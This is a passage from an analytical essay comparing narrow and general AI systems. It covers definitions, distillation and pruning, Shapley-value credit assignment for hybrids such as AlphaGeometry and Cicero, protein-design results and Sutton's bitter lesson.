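The same definition includes systems that do many distinct tasks within one field, such as structural biology. One example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps this category and explains that people can adapt models trained to predict protein structure to other problems, such as finding where small molecules bind or designing ring-shaped peptides. Such a broad category is reasonable for a report about risk, since a model with many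 uses in biology has many possible misuses. But AlphaFold 3 can't translate a sentence or play chess, and most people who propose narrow AI as an alternative to general AI would surely call it narrow. Whether it meets the definition depends on how different two tasks must be to count as distinct, which the definition doesn't specify.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, also hold that a general-purpose model remains one after fine-tuning, even if it is now used for a single prediction task. They base this mainly on how developers built the model. Pretraining gives a general-purpose model an internal representation that is useful for many tasks, and fine-tuning adjusts this representation but still relies on it. Developers who want a task-specific model to do something new usually rebuild it from scratch.

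This matches how people make such models, but it has the awkward implication that a junk filter made from a language model is still general-purpose, even if it couldn't write a poem without retraining. Wang and colleagues notice a similar difficulty with BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor. BERT's pretraining fits their definition, but it doesn't generate fluent text, which people usually expect of a general-purpose model.

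Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, rejects the usual approach of counting tasks. He calls a system narrow if a person has to change it whenever its circumstances demand new behaviour. Writing a prompt counts as changing it, so he concludes that even the large pretrained models are mostly narrow. Narrowness comes in degrees, and a system that needs a hundred human interventions is narrower than one that needs ten. He proposes an index,

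α = (1 − h / h_max) · ρ,

where h is the number of settings a person must choose for each new task, h_max is the number for a system tuned entirely by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the hand-tuned one's. Suppose the hand-tuned system needs 50 settings, and another needs five and performs 90% as well. Its index is (1 − 0.1) × 0.9, or 0.81.

The index is useful as a reminder that people do much of the work of adapting AI systems, but it has two problems as a measure of narrowness. It gives the same weight to typing a sentence and to choosing a network's design, although one takes seconds and the other may take months of experiments. It also depends on which tasks you include. AlphaZero would score close to 1 across chess, shogi and Go because its designers hardly changed its settings between games, even though each network was narrow. Kriuk accepts that the index is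 crude and relative to a set of tasks, and reports no experiments that use it.

The ability test in the EU's definition seems the most useful for the history of AI-complete tasks, along with separately recording whether each system needed broad pretraining. Calling every model derived from a general model "general-purpose" makes sense for tracking risks through a supply chain, but it would hide that some of them can do only one thing.

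### Turning a general model into a narrow one

If broad training is necessary but broad abilities are unwanted, engineers can try to train a general model and then extract a single skill from it. There are two common ways to do this.

In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". For each input, the teacher gives a probability pᵢ to every possible output i, and training adjusts the student's probabilities qᵢ to minimize

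Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

which is zero when the two networks agree exactly. The student learns more from each example this way than from the right answer alone, because it also sees which wrong answers the teacher found plausible. To get a narrow student, the engineers use only inputs from the task they want.

Pruning deletes parts of the general model. An engineer can switch off each neuron in turn, measure how much the error on the chosen task changes, and delete the neurons that affect it least. A little more training on the task then restores most of the lost performance.

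Michaud and colleagues compared these methods on predicting Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights, and retrained the rest on Python. They also trained networks with the same kind of architecture from random weights, some on Python alone and some by distillation from a larger Llama model. For a given size and accuracy, the pruned models needed much less new data than either alternative. This is further evidence that pretraining helps with a narrow task, though the comparison doesn't count the original pretraining, and the researchers did not tune each method to its best performance. Pruning also did better on a much simpler task, recognising handwritten even digits.

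It is less clear whether the pruned model is really narrow. In a version of the odd-or-even task, the researchers trained networks on two unrelated sets of skills and pruned them to keep only one. They deleted as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the wanted skills. A little retraining then often brought back part of the unwanted skills as well. How much came back varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and in some the unwanted skills were gone.

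A penalty during further training made the removal more reliable. If θᵢ are the weights and each group g contains the weights of one neuron, the penalty is proportional to

Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²),

which pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero unless the wanted skill needs them. After this treatment, the team could not recover the unwanted skill however many neurons they removed.

The researchers did not repeat this check on the language models. They measured how well the pruned Llama predicted Python, but not whether it could still discuss history or chemistry, so we can't tell from their results how much unrelated ability survives in a realistic case. One observation suggests that a clean separation would be hard. Once they had retrained the models, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. If the model had kept its Python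 skills in a few dedicated neurons, random deletion should have done more damage.

Distillation might leave less general ability than pruning does, because a student that starts from random weights learns only from the chosen inputs. But Python files contain comments in English, and a student that learns to predict them will learn some English. The EU's guidelines treat the two methods differently. When developers estimate whether a model has passed the higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations, at which the Act presumes "systemic risk", they need not count the computing that went into a distilled model's teacher. They must count the computing behind any existing weights they build on, which seems to cover pruning. A company could therefore distil a capable model from a very large one and stay below the threshold, although the Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

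How far these methods can go depends on what general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues suggest that it may be a large collection of separate skills, in which case engineers should in principle be able to copy out the ones they want. If it comes from one algorithm that the model uses for everything, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be much harder to make, because the algorithm engineers would need to keep is also what makes the model general.

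## How to credit systems that join a general model to specialist tools

Instead of extracting a specialist skill from a general model, engineers can connect the model to a component that already has the skill, such as a solver, a search engine or a chess network. When a hybrid system like this does something difficult, both people who credit narrow systems and people who credit general models can claim it as support. To judge between them, we have to work out how much each part contributed.

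How to credit a combined system depends partly on how its parts are connected. A chat assistant that sends a long multiplication to a calculator and reads back the result is calling a tool. In a fused system, a general model reads the internal numbers of a specialist network directly, and the two run as a single system. A general model can also write a specialist program, which then runs without the model.

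### Dividing the credit between two parts

Researchers usually measure a part's contribution with an ablation, in which they remove the part and see how far the score falls. Suppose a language model and a calculator work together on 100 arithmetic word problems, each with five possible answers:

| Parts in use | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Neither (guessing) | 20 |
| Calculator alone | 20 |
| Language model alone | 50 |
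| Both | 90 |

The calculator alone does no better than guessing, because it can't read the questions. Together, the calculator and the language model get 70 more answers right than guessing would. Removing the calculator lowers the score by 40 answers, and removing the language model lowers it by 70. These losses add up to 110, more than the total gain of 70, because the 40 answers that need both parts are counted twice.

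You can make the losses add up to 70 by removing the parts one after the other, but then each part's credit depends on the order, even though the system is the same. If you remove the calculator first, the score drops from 90 to 50 and then to 20, so the calculator gets credit for 40 answers and the model for 30. If you remove the model first, the score drops straight to 20, and the model gets credit for all 70.

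In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to a similar problem, how to divide the earnings of a group of people who cooperate. His method takes the average over every possible order. If v is the score that a set of parts achieves, the Shapley value of part A in a system of two parts is

½[v(A) − v(neither)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)].

For the language model this is ½(50 − 20) + ½(90 − 20) = 50, and for the calculator it is ½(20 − 20) + ½(90 − 50) = 20. The shares now add up to 70. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that always divides the whole gain, gives interchangeable parts equal shares, gives nothing to a part that never affects the score, and, when the scores of two tests are added, gives each part the sum of its shares on the two tests.

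The Shapley value gives a definite way to divide credit among a system's parts, but the result can mislead. A car needs both its engine and its key to run, so the Shapley value gives each half the credit for every journey, although a new key is far easier to make than a new engine. It therefore also helps to replace a part with the best available alternative and measure how much the score changes. Shapley's method also needs a score for every combination of parts, which means four scores for two parts and 1,024 for ten, and researchers often publish only a few of them.

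### AlphaGeometry and a general model in its place

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, has unusually informative ablations (tests with parts of the system removed). It joins a language model to a symbolic engine, a program that applies rules of geometry and algebra to the known facts until it can deduce nothing new (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*).

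The engine cannot add points to a diagram, so it cannot finish a proof that needs a new one. For example, to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB equals AC, you can add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match. The language model proposes a point, the engine runs again with that point included, and these steps repeat until the system finds a proof or reaches a limit.

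To train the language model, Trinh's team generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and let the engine deduce whatever it could. They then traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If the proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion, they treated it as an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million different theorems and proofs, about 9 million of which included such a point. The team pretrained the model on all of them and then fine-tuned it on the 9 million.

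They tested several versions on 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points suggested by hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry without pretraining | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | 23 |

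The version with GPT-4 is a true case of a general model calling a specialist tool. All four scores needed to divide the credit are available, since a system with neither part solves nothing. GPT-4's Shapley value is ½(0 − 0) + ½(15 − 14), or half a problem, and the engine's is 14.5. The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-4 alone had to write whole proofs in ordinary language, but the engine clearly deserves almost all the credit.

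AlphaGeometry is a narrow system made of two narrow parts, a language model and a logic engine. The language model has 151 million weights and a vocabulary of 757 tokens, and it was trained from scratch on only the generated geometry proofs. People often describe AlphaGeometry as a language model with a logic engine attached, which wrongly makes it sound like a partial success for general models. Replacing GPT-4 with this small language model raised the score from 15 to 25, so at the time the engine worked much better with a narrow model than with a general one.

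The small network's share of the credit is harder to determine, because Trinh and colleagues give no score for it without the engine. If it would have solved nothing alone, its Shapley value is 5.5 problems and the engine's is 19.5. The system solved seven more problems with the network than with the hand-written rules, which had a similar amount of computing time.

Even that figure depends on the other tools available. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wu's method, an older technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations, solved 15 of the 30 problems. Trinh's team had credited it with ten. Combining Wu's method with the symbolic engine solved 21 problems without a language model, and adding it to AlphaGeometry solved 27. So the language model adds 11 problems to what the engine solves alone, but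 only six to what the engine solves with Wu's method.

The system scored lower without pretraining. Most of the pretraining proofs contain only deductions, which the engine handles during a test, but learning to predict them made the language model better at suggesting points. Trinh and colleagues reason that a useful suggestion has to suit the engine that will use it. This is a small example of a narrow skill benefiting from training on a related one, as in the odd-or-even experiments, though here all the training was in geometry.

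AlphaGeometry's formal language could express only 75% of the olympiad's geometry problems, and it excluded inequalities and combinatorial geometry. The system was still useful alongside AlphaProof, a broader prover. Hubert and colleagues used AlphaGeometry 2 instead of AlphaProof for the 2024 olympiad's pure geometry problem because Lean's library lacked the definitions needed to state many such problems.

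### Cicero, where the planner directed the language model

In a chat assistant, the general model decides when to use the calculator. Meta's Cicero (2022) reversed this arrangement. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. A planning component, trained partly by self-play, predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves. It then passed the intended moves to a language model, which wrote messages consistent with them.

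Meta's researchers pretrained Cicero's language model, which had 2.7 billion weights, on text from the internet and fine-tuned it on messages from about 40,000 online games of Diplomacy. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

Cicero's success at Diplomacy seems to owe more to strategy than to language, although negotiation is what sets the game apart from chess. Meta had also built Diplodocus, a planner with no language model, which got the best average score in a tournament with people under rules that ban messages. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people. They concluded that Cicero won through strategy and was still limited at deceiving and persuading.

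Cicero's language model may still have been necessary, because a player who never answers messages in the ordinary game will struggle to find allies. The system could therefore have needed the model to take part but owed most of its advantage to something else.

### Queen, a language model with a chess network inside

Queen, the hybrid chess system, has a rating of 2697. Bhaskar and colleagues built it because chess engines can't explain their moves and general models play too weakly for their explanations to be trusted. They fused Leela, a chess network with 240 million weights, and SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion weights.

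Leela represents a position as 64 lists of numbers, one for each square. The researchers added layers to SmolLM3 that apply the Transformer's attention formula, taking q from the language model and k and v from Leela. This lets SmolLM3 use Leela's lists for every word it writes.

At first these new layers carried no useful information, so the researchers trained them with a curriculum of questions while keeping both original networks frozen. The early questions ask which piece is on a given square. Later ones give a series of moves and ask, for example, which pieces would then attack a certain square. After the curriculum, they trained Queen on about 8,400 written explanations from GPT-5.6-Sol. They then improved it over seven rounds in which it analysed the positions after its best candidate moves and learned from the combined analysis.

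Each round was expensive, so they ran their ablations on an early version, before the first one:

| Early version of Queen | Rating | First move sound in tactical puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Written list of pieces in place of Leela | 514 | 9.7% |
| Leela kept, curriculum skipped | 514 | 1.3% |

Removing Leela lowered the rating by 1,268 points, to 514, and so did skipping the curriculum. The method gives 514 to a player that loses all 32 games, so neither version could have scored lower. The equal drops therefore don't show that Leela and the curriculum mattered equally. On the puzzles, the version without the curriculum did much worse than the version without Leela.

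The two losses add up to 2,536 points, twice the distance from the complete version to the floor. This is the same double counting as with the calculator, but more extreme, because the early version could do almost nothing unless it had both. The ablation shows that Leela and the curriculum were necessary at that stage, but not how to divide the credit. Nobody has repeated it on the finished Queen.

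Leela alone is a stronger player than Queen, so if playing strength is the only measure, attaching the language model made things worse. But Leela can't explain its moves, so it would score nothing alone on a test of explanations. How we divide the credit depends on whether we care about playing strength or explanations. Queen also does more than put Leela's choices into words, since it chose a different move from Leela in 538 of 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves.

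An ablation of the finished system would also miss the programs that helped only in training. Besides GPT-5.6-Sol, these included Stockfish, which filtered out bad moves, and another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, which combined the analyses. The researchers tested one replacement, using templates filled in from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation function instead of GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations. After three rounds, this version was rated 2497 and the original 2346. Queen did not need a leading general model as its teacher, although it still contained a small general model.

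### General models that write specialist programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used a language model to write programs for mathematical problems. One was the cap set problem, in which each point has n coordinates, each with three possible values, and the goal is to find as many points as possible with no three in a line. The card game Set uses the four-dimensional version, in which the largest such collection has 20 cards.

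FunSearch's language model wrote short functions that give each point a priority. A fixed program then went through the points in order of priority, added each one to a set unless it completed a line, and counted the points in the set. FunSearch put the best functions back into the language model's input to generate a better one. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, while mathematicians' previous best was 496.

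AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to longer programs, using Google's Gemini models. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Results got worse in ablation tests that stopped feeding earlier programs back to the models, and also in tests that used only a small language model.

Testing the finished programs would not have shown how much Gemini contributed, because they run without it. Google uses one of them, a short formula for assigning jobs to computers, in its data centers. The formula would work just as well if Gemini no longer existed, so an ablation of the finished program would measure Gemini's contribution as zero. Gemini's role was like that of Deep Blue's engineers, who also designed a narrow system that could run without them.

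Programs that play a complicated game are harder to write. *StarCraft: Brood War* is a 1998 strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each of nine general models one hour to write a program that plays the game. The models could compile their programs, play practice games and read the records, but could not search the web.

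GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but they won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written ones. The one-hour limit was severe, and the people who wrote the opponents had no such deadline. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) noted in the first version of the test that the best models now gain significantly from working longer than an hour. But the games used only three small maps, which made the task easier than a normal tournament between such programs.

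The models also had help from human programmers. Each started with a simple program that could only mine resources, the source code of three demonstration players, and two ready-made libraries, one for simulating battles and one for analysing maps. All the models had the same help, so the ranking is fair, but some of the credit for each program's success belongs to the people who wrote that code. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents during the hour, although Claude Fable 5.1 came close to third place while practising almost entirely against weaker ones.

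### GPT-6 and protein design

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so biologists want to design small proteins, called binders, that do this. A binder needs a three-dimensional shape that fits the target and a sequence of amino acids that will fold into that shape. Specialist networks normally design both. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design shapes and sequences by reasoning and writing code.

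In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed shapes for proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialist models then supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding, including at least one for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist network for designing protein shapes, reported 19%. The two experiments shared only some of their targets, so the difference does not precisely measure how far GPT-6.2 was behind.

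The 10.9% measures the whole chain. A bad sequence can ruin a good shape, and good screening can raise a weak designer's score by discarding its failures. To divide the credit, researchers would have to put shapes from RFdiffusion through the same sequencing and screening for the same five targets, and test GPT-6.2's shapes without the specialists' help.

A second experiment tested GPT-6.2's ability to write sequences. GPT-6.2 rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that touch their target, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) still bound. It also redesigned fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, and 179 of 272 (66%) still bound. Both rates are much higher than 10.9%, but GPT-6.2 started from proteins that already worked. 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026) adds that OpenAI still used specialist models, including Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, to screen candidates.

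Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported a higher success rate with a different division of labor. Claude designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded with 14 of them, and 354 of its 1,320 designs (27%) bound (Vonk, 2026, *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*). But Claude got its candidates by choosing and running specialist models. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) argues that Claude's achievement was to coordinate tools that protein designers already use every day. Anthropic also gave Claude about 30,000 tokens of instructions on which tools to use, when to use them and how they tend to fail, so some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote those instructions.

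GPT-6.2 itself did a step that Claude had left to specialist tools. OpenAI also compared its models with RFdiffusion at this step on MotifBench, a computer test in which a model has to build a protein around a required fragment. OpenAI's newest internal model, also a general model, succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. In Trinh's geometry experiment, by contrast, the combined system had done far worse with a general model than with a specialist. No laboratory has yet tested the MotifBench designs.

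## What the bitter lesson shows about methods and about models

People often justify building ever larger general models by citing *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial, error and reward. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Predicting from this that general models will replace narrow systems requires a further premise about the benefits of training on many tasks, and the evidence for that premise is mixed.

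### Sutton's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, at an exponential rate.
2. AI researchers often build their own knowledge of a task into their systems, and this helps in the short term.
3. In the long run these systems stop improving, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back progress.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton concludes that search and learning eventually overtake methods that rely on human knowledge.

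The bitter lesson depends heavily on the claim that built-in knowledge stops helping. Suppose computing power doubles every 18 months, which is about tenfold in five years. If an expert's knowledge of a task helps as much as a tenfold increase in computing power, a program without that knowledge will do as well on a computer five years newer as the expert's program does now. But the expert's program can run on the newer computer too, and if it gained as much from the extra computing power, it would always stay ahead.

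Sutton gives three reasons why adding human knowledge to a program usually doesn't combine well with methods that scale. It takes time away from work on those methods, researchers become attached to their approach, and the added knowledge complicates the program in ways that make it harder to use more computation. These are tendencies, and Sutton told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), that the lesson is an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

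"The Bitter Lesson" uses chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that did much more computation won. In vision, programmers first wrote systems that looked for edges or simple solid shapes, and later replaced these with neural networks that learn what to look for.

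Go is the strongest of these examples, because AlphaZero beat earlier versions of AlphaGo without using any human games. Chess is a weaker example, because Deep Blue relied on a hand-built evaluation function as well as massive search. Even the vision networks contain some human knowledge. Sutton notes that they use convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image because an object can appear anywhere in it.

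The economist Brad DeLong (2025) reposted the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* and asked which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to hold. Sutton's four successes do not show which problems those are.

### Why the lesson is about methods

Sutton's conclusion is about general methods, not general models. The winners in his examples were mostly narrow systems, such as chess programs and speech recognisers.

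Chess networks built on the Transformer show the distinction clearly, because general language models use the same design. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-weight Transformer on chess alone. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

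The network reads a position and a possible move as 79 tokens or fewer. It then gives a probability pᵢ to each of 128 equal ranges of winning chance, from 0% to 100%. If zᵢ is the value of range i, the estimated value of the move is

Σ pᵢ zᵢ,

and the network plays the move with the highest estimate. It does not look ahead.

In fast games on Lichess, the chess network reached a rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. The general model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct reached 1755 against programs. Larger versions of the chess network played better, as Sutton's lesson would predict, though they were still narrow systems. Against programs, versions with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million weights reached 2054, 2156 and 2299.

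The network still relied indirectly on human knowledge, because Stockfish's evaluation network had learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. The new network was also about 400 points weaker than the version of Stockfish it was trained to imitate. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another chess-only Transformer, built to play strongly rather than to imitate an engine. It could recognise a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and find the one move that drew.

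*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (Junkin and Nathanson, 2025) compared chess networks with and without general pretraining. It estimated their ratings from 1,000 games against each of 11 levels of Stockfish.

| Network | Training | Rating | Chose Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the board | Chess only | 2680 | Over 60% |
| Llama, reads the board | General text, then chess | 2630 | 58% |
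| Reads the list of moves | Chess only | About 2000 | 40% |

General pretraining gave Llama no visible advantage over the network trained only on chess. The comparison isn't exact, because the chess-only network could use the whole board at once, while Llama, like most language models, could use only the tokens before the one it was processing. Each result also comes from a single training run. Still, a network can play at this level without general abilities or general training data.

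### The missing premise

Supporters of general models who argue from Sutton's conclusion need to show that training on many tasks improves performance on each of them. How large the improvement must be depends on what someone wants to build.

Suppose there are n tasks and a total computing budget of C. Let Gᵢ(C) be the score on task i of one general model trained on all the tasks with the whole budget, and let Sᵢ(C) be the score of a specialist trained on task i alone with the same budget. A company that needs all n tasks should prefer the general model if

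Gᵢ(C) > Sᵢ(C/n)

for most tasks, because it would otherwise have to divide the budget among n specialists. Someone who needs only one task can spend everything on it, and should prefer the general model only if

Gᵢ(C) > Sᵢ(C).

This is much harder to satisfy, and it is the comparison that matters to people who want a single narrow superhuman system.

Mathematical results don't settle the question. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a general model with no avoidable error on a mixture of tasks matches every specialist on its own task. In this ideal case, generality neither harms nor improves performance on the specialist's task. But real models have limited capacity. *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* (2026) analyses a model that can store only R bits about an input with d independent features.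 A generalist gives each feature R/d bits, while a specialist that needs only k of them gives each R/k. With 100 bits and ten features, a specialist in two features can use 50 bits for each, compared with the generalist's ten. The specialist can perform better if its features matter more than average.

### Evidence from games and robots

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a single network from DeepMind that could caption images, chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 simulated control tasks. The experts were mostly specialist programs that Gato had learned to imitate, so these scores show that one network can learn many skills, but not that learning one skill helped it learn another.

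A fairer comparison is with a network of the same size that the researchers trained only on Atari games. It beat the average human score on 44 games, while Gato did so on 23. The researchers suggested that a larger Gato would do better, but they had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time. A later agent of the same kind, described in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024), averaged 65.8% of expert performance overall but only 14.1% on Atari.

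The Gato team also tested whether broad training helped with new tasks. They pretrained smaller versions of the model on different data, then fine-tuned each on a limited number of demonstrations of a task it had not seen. The table compares the results with those of a network that had no pretraining.

| New task | Pretrained on everything | Pretrained on the same family of tasks | Pretrained on text and images only |
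|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Best | Close second | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than the same family | Close to the maximum score | Helpful |
| Atari boxing | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

The team thought that pictures and captions helped with the apples because the simulated world looks fairly natural, and that boxing looks too different from the other data. Broad training gave a much bigger advantage when a real robot had to stack a blue object on a green one. After 500 human demonstrations, a fine-tuned Gato succeeded 60% of the time and a network trained from scratch 0.5%. Gato's fine-tuning also included some simulated demonstrations. The most useful experience came from a very similar task, stacking red objects on blue ones, which Gato had already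 learned.

*RoboCat* (2023) extended this approach to 253 tasks and five kinds of robot, two of them simulated. The same year, the Open X-Embodiment collaboration pooled data from 22 kinds of robot to test whether data from one kind help another. For laboratories with little data, a model trained on the pool beat most of their own methods. For those with plenty, it did no better than a model trained on one robot's data, and only a much larger model benefited from the pool.

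More recently, *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) measured cost as well as success. The experiment started with a general robot model that could pick up household objects in simulation about 30% of the time. The model then practised on between one and 144 tasks, the largest set combining 12 objects with 12 scenes each. In the most successful methods, a second network, the critic, learned from these attempts to predict how well an action would work out.

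Models trained on a single task were slightly better at it than models trained on many. But 16 separate runs took 2.9 times as many training steps as one run on all 16 tasks, with similar results. For someone who needed only one task, a separate run took less than a fifth as many steps as the joint run.

Practising many tasks also raised success by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 points with new objects, whereas practising one task often made the model worse at others. The improvement was greatest when the new objects resembled familiar ones. For example, practice with spatulas helped with knives. Practising with one object in 16 different scenes hardly helped with new objects. On LIBERO, whose robot tasks differ more from one another, Korniak and colleagues found forgetting but no improvement on new tasks. All their specialists started from the same general model, so the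 experiment doesn't show how well a robot would do with narrow training from the beginning.

### Evidence from language models

Language models transfer skills more clearly, especially when examples of the new task are scarce. In 2021 Danny Hernandez and colleagues pretrained models on English text and fine-tuned them to predict Python code. They then worked out how much extra Python a model without pretraining would have needed to do as well. When Python was scarce, this amount was roughly

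D_T = k · D_F^0.18 · P^0.38,

where D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, P is the number of weights and k is a constant. By this formula, a model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much benefit from its pretraining. But ten times as much Python increases the benefit only about 1.5 times, so English contributes a shrinking share of what the model learns. This fits the T5 result for French translation, where examples were plentiful and pretraining made no difference.

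These measurements don't count the resources used for pretraining. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) compares two approaches with equal training budgets. The researchers trained one model on a mixture of subjects for 20 billion tokens. They also trained four specialists for about 5 billion tokens each, then merged them by taking a weighted average of their weights. The merged model did better, especially on tests of particular skills such as mathematics. This is evidence against the idea that mixing tasks during training always helps. It doesn't show that narrow systems are better, because the merged model is general and all the models were learning to imitate a language model that already had broad training.

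Transfer can occur between tasks that look nothing alike. In *TRON* (2026), researchers trained image-reasoning models, each on one type of ability. The model trained on mathematics improved by 20 points at solving mazes without practising them, and it beat a model trained on diagrams at reasoning about scientific charts. The researchers attributed the transfer to the ability to reason through several steps. If they are right, someone building a narrow maze solver might want to include mathematics in its training, but would not necessarily need poetry or history.

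These experiments support the claim that training one general model costs less than training a separate specialist for each task. They give much weaker support to the claim that a general model beats a specialist trained with the whole budget. Broad training helps most when data are scarce and tasks share skills, but it may lower a small model's performance on each task. None of the experiments compares a leading general model with a specialist that cost as much to train.

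### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton doubts that large language models follow his lesson. He told Patel that they are clearly a way to use massive computation, but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from text that people wrote. The supply of that text is limited, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, and that would be another example of the bitter lesson.

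Sutton also argued that a model trained on text learns to predict what a person would say, but not what will happen in the world if it acts. In his view, it has no goal that would make one action better than another, so it cannot learn from whether an action worked. Patel replied that developers can give a language model goals through reinforcement learning, as they had for olympiad mathematics. Sutton considered mathematics a special case, because working out the consequences of assumptions is different from learning how the physical world behaves.

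Patel also raised the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero's designers had to train a separate system for each game. Sutton said they hadn't tried to build one agent for all the games. But he was pessimistic about transfer in general and said, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." In his view, training makes a network solve the problems it has seen, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the solution will work well on new ones. When it does, he thinks, that is because researchers kept trying designs until they found a good one.

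The robot experiments show that his remark about transfer is too sweeping if taken literally, but they fit his explanation. Korniak's team compared several training methods on the same tasks, and the one that only imitated successful attempts improved much less on new objects than those that used a critic.

In a follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel accepted that language models learn inefficiently and stop learning once people start using them, but he rejected Sutton's sharp division between imitation and experience. He argued that reinforcement learning could not have produced an olympiad medallist from a network with random weights, because it would almost never have found a correct proof to learn from, and that human text gets a model to the point where it can learn from experience. He compared text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were a necessary step towards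 other sources of energy. He added that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it had started from human games.

Sutton agrees that starting with human knowledge isn't wrong in principle, but he objects that researchers who do so tend to get stuck there. The mathematical results of 2026 favour Patel's side so far, since models that began with human text proved things no person had. They don't refute Sutton's prediction, because he didn't say when systems that learn from experience would take over, and he had already treated mathematics as a separate case. One reply in the LessWrong discussion *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* suggested that the two were talking past each other, with Patel thinking of science and engineering and Sutton of how infants learn.

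By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that they had made enormous scaling possible but that reliance on human knowledge would eventually hold them back. Training models on artificial data would not solve this, because people still have to decide which data are good, and any simulated world is far simpler than the real one. He told 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that the field's focus on human data over the previous eight years had disappointed him. Sutton now has a financial interest in the question. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time.

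Even if Sutton is right about human data, narrow systems won't necessarily win. AlphaZero learned entirely from experience and each copy could play only one game, while language models learned from human text and can do many things. Sutton wants a single agent that learns about everything it encounters, including both chess and Atari games, which would make it more general than today's language models.

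## Whether cheap verification and simulation separate the two kinds of victory

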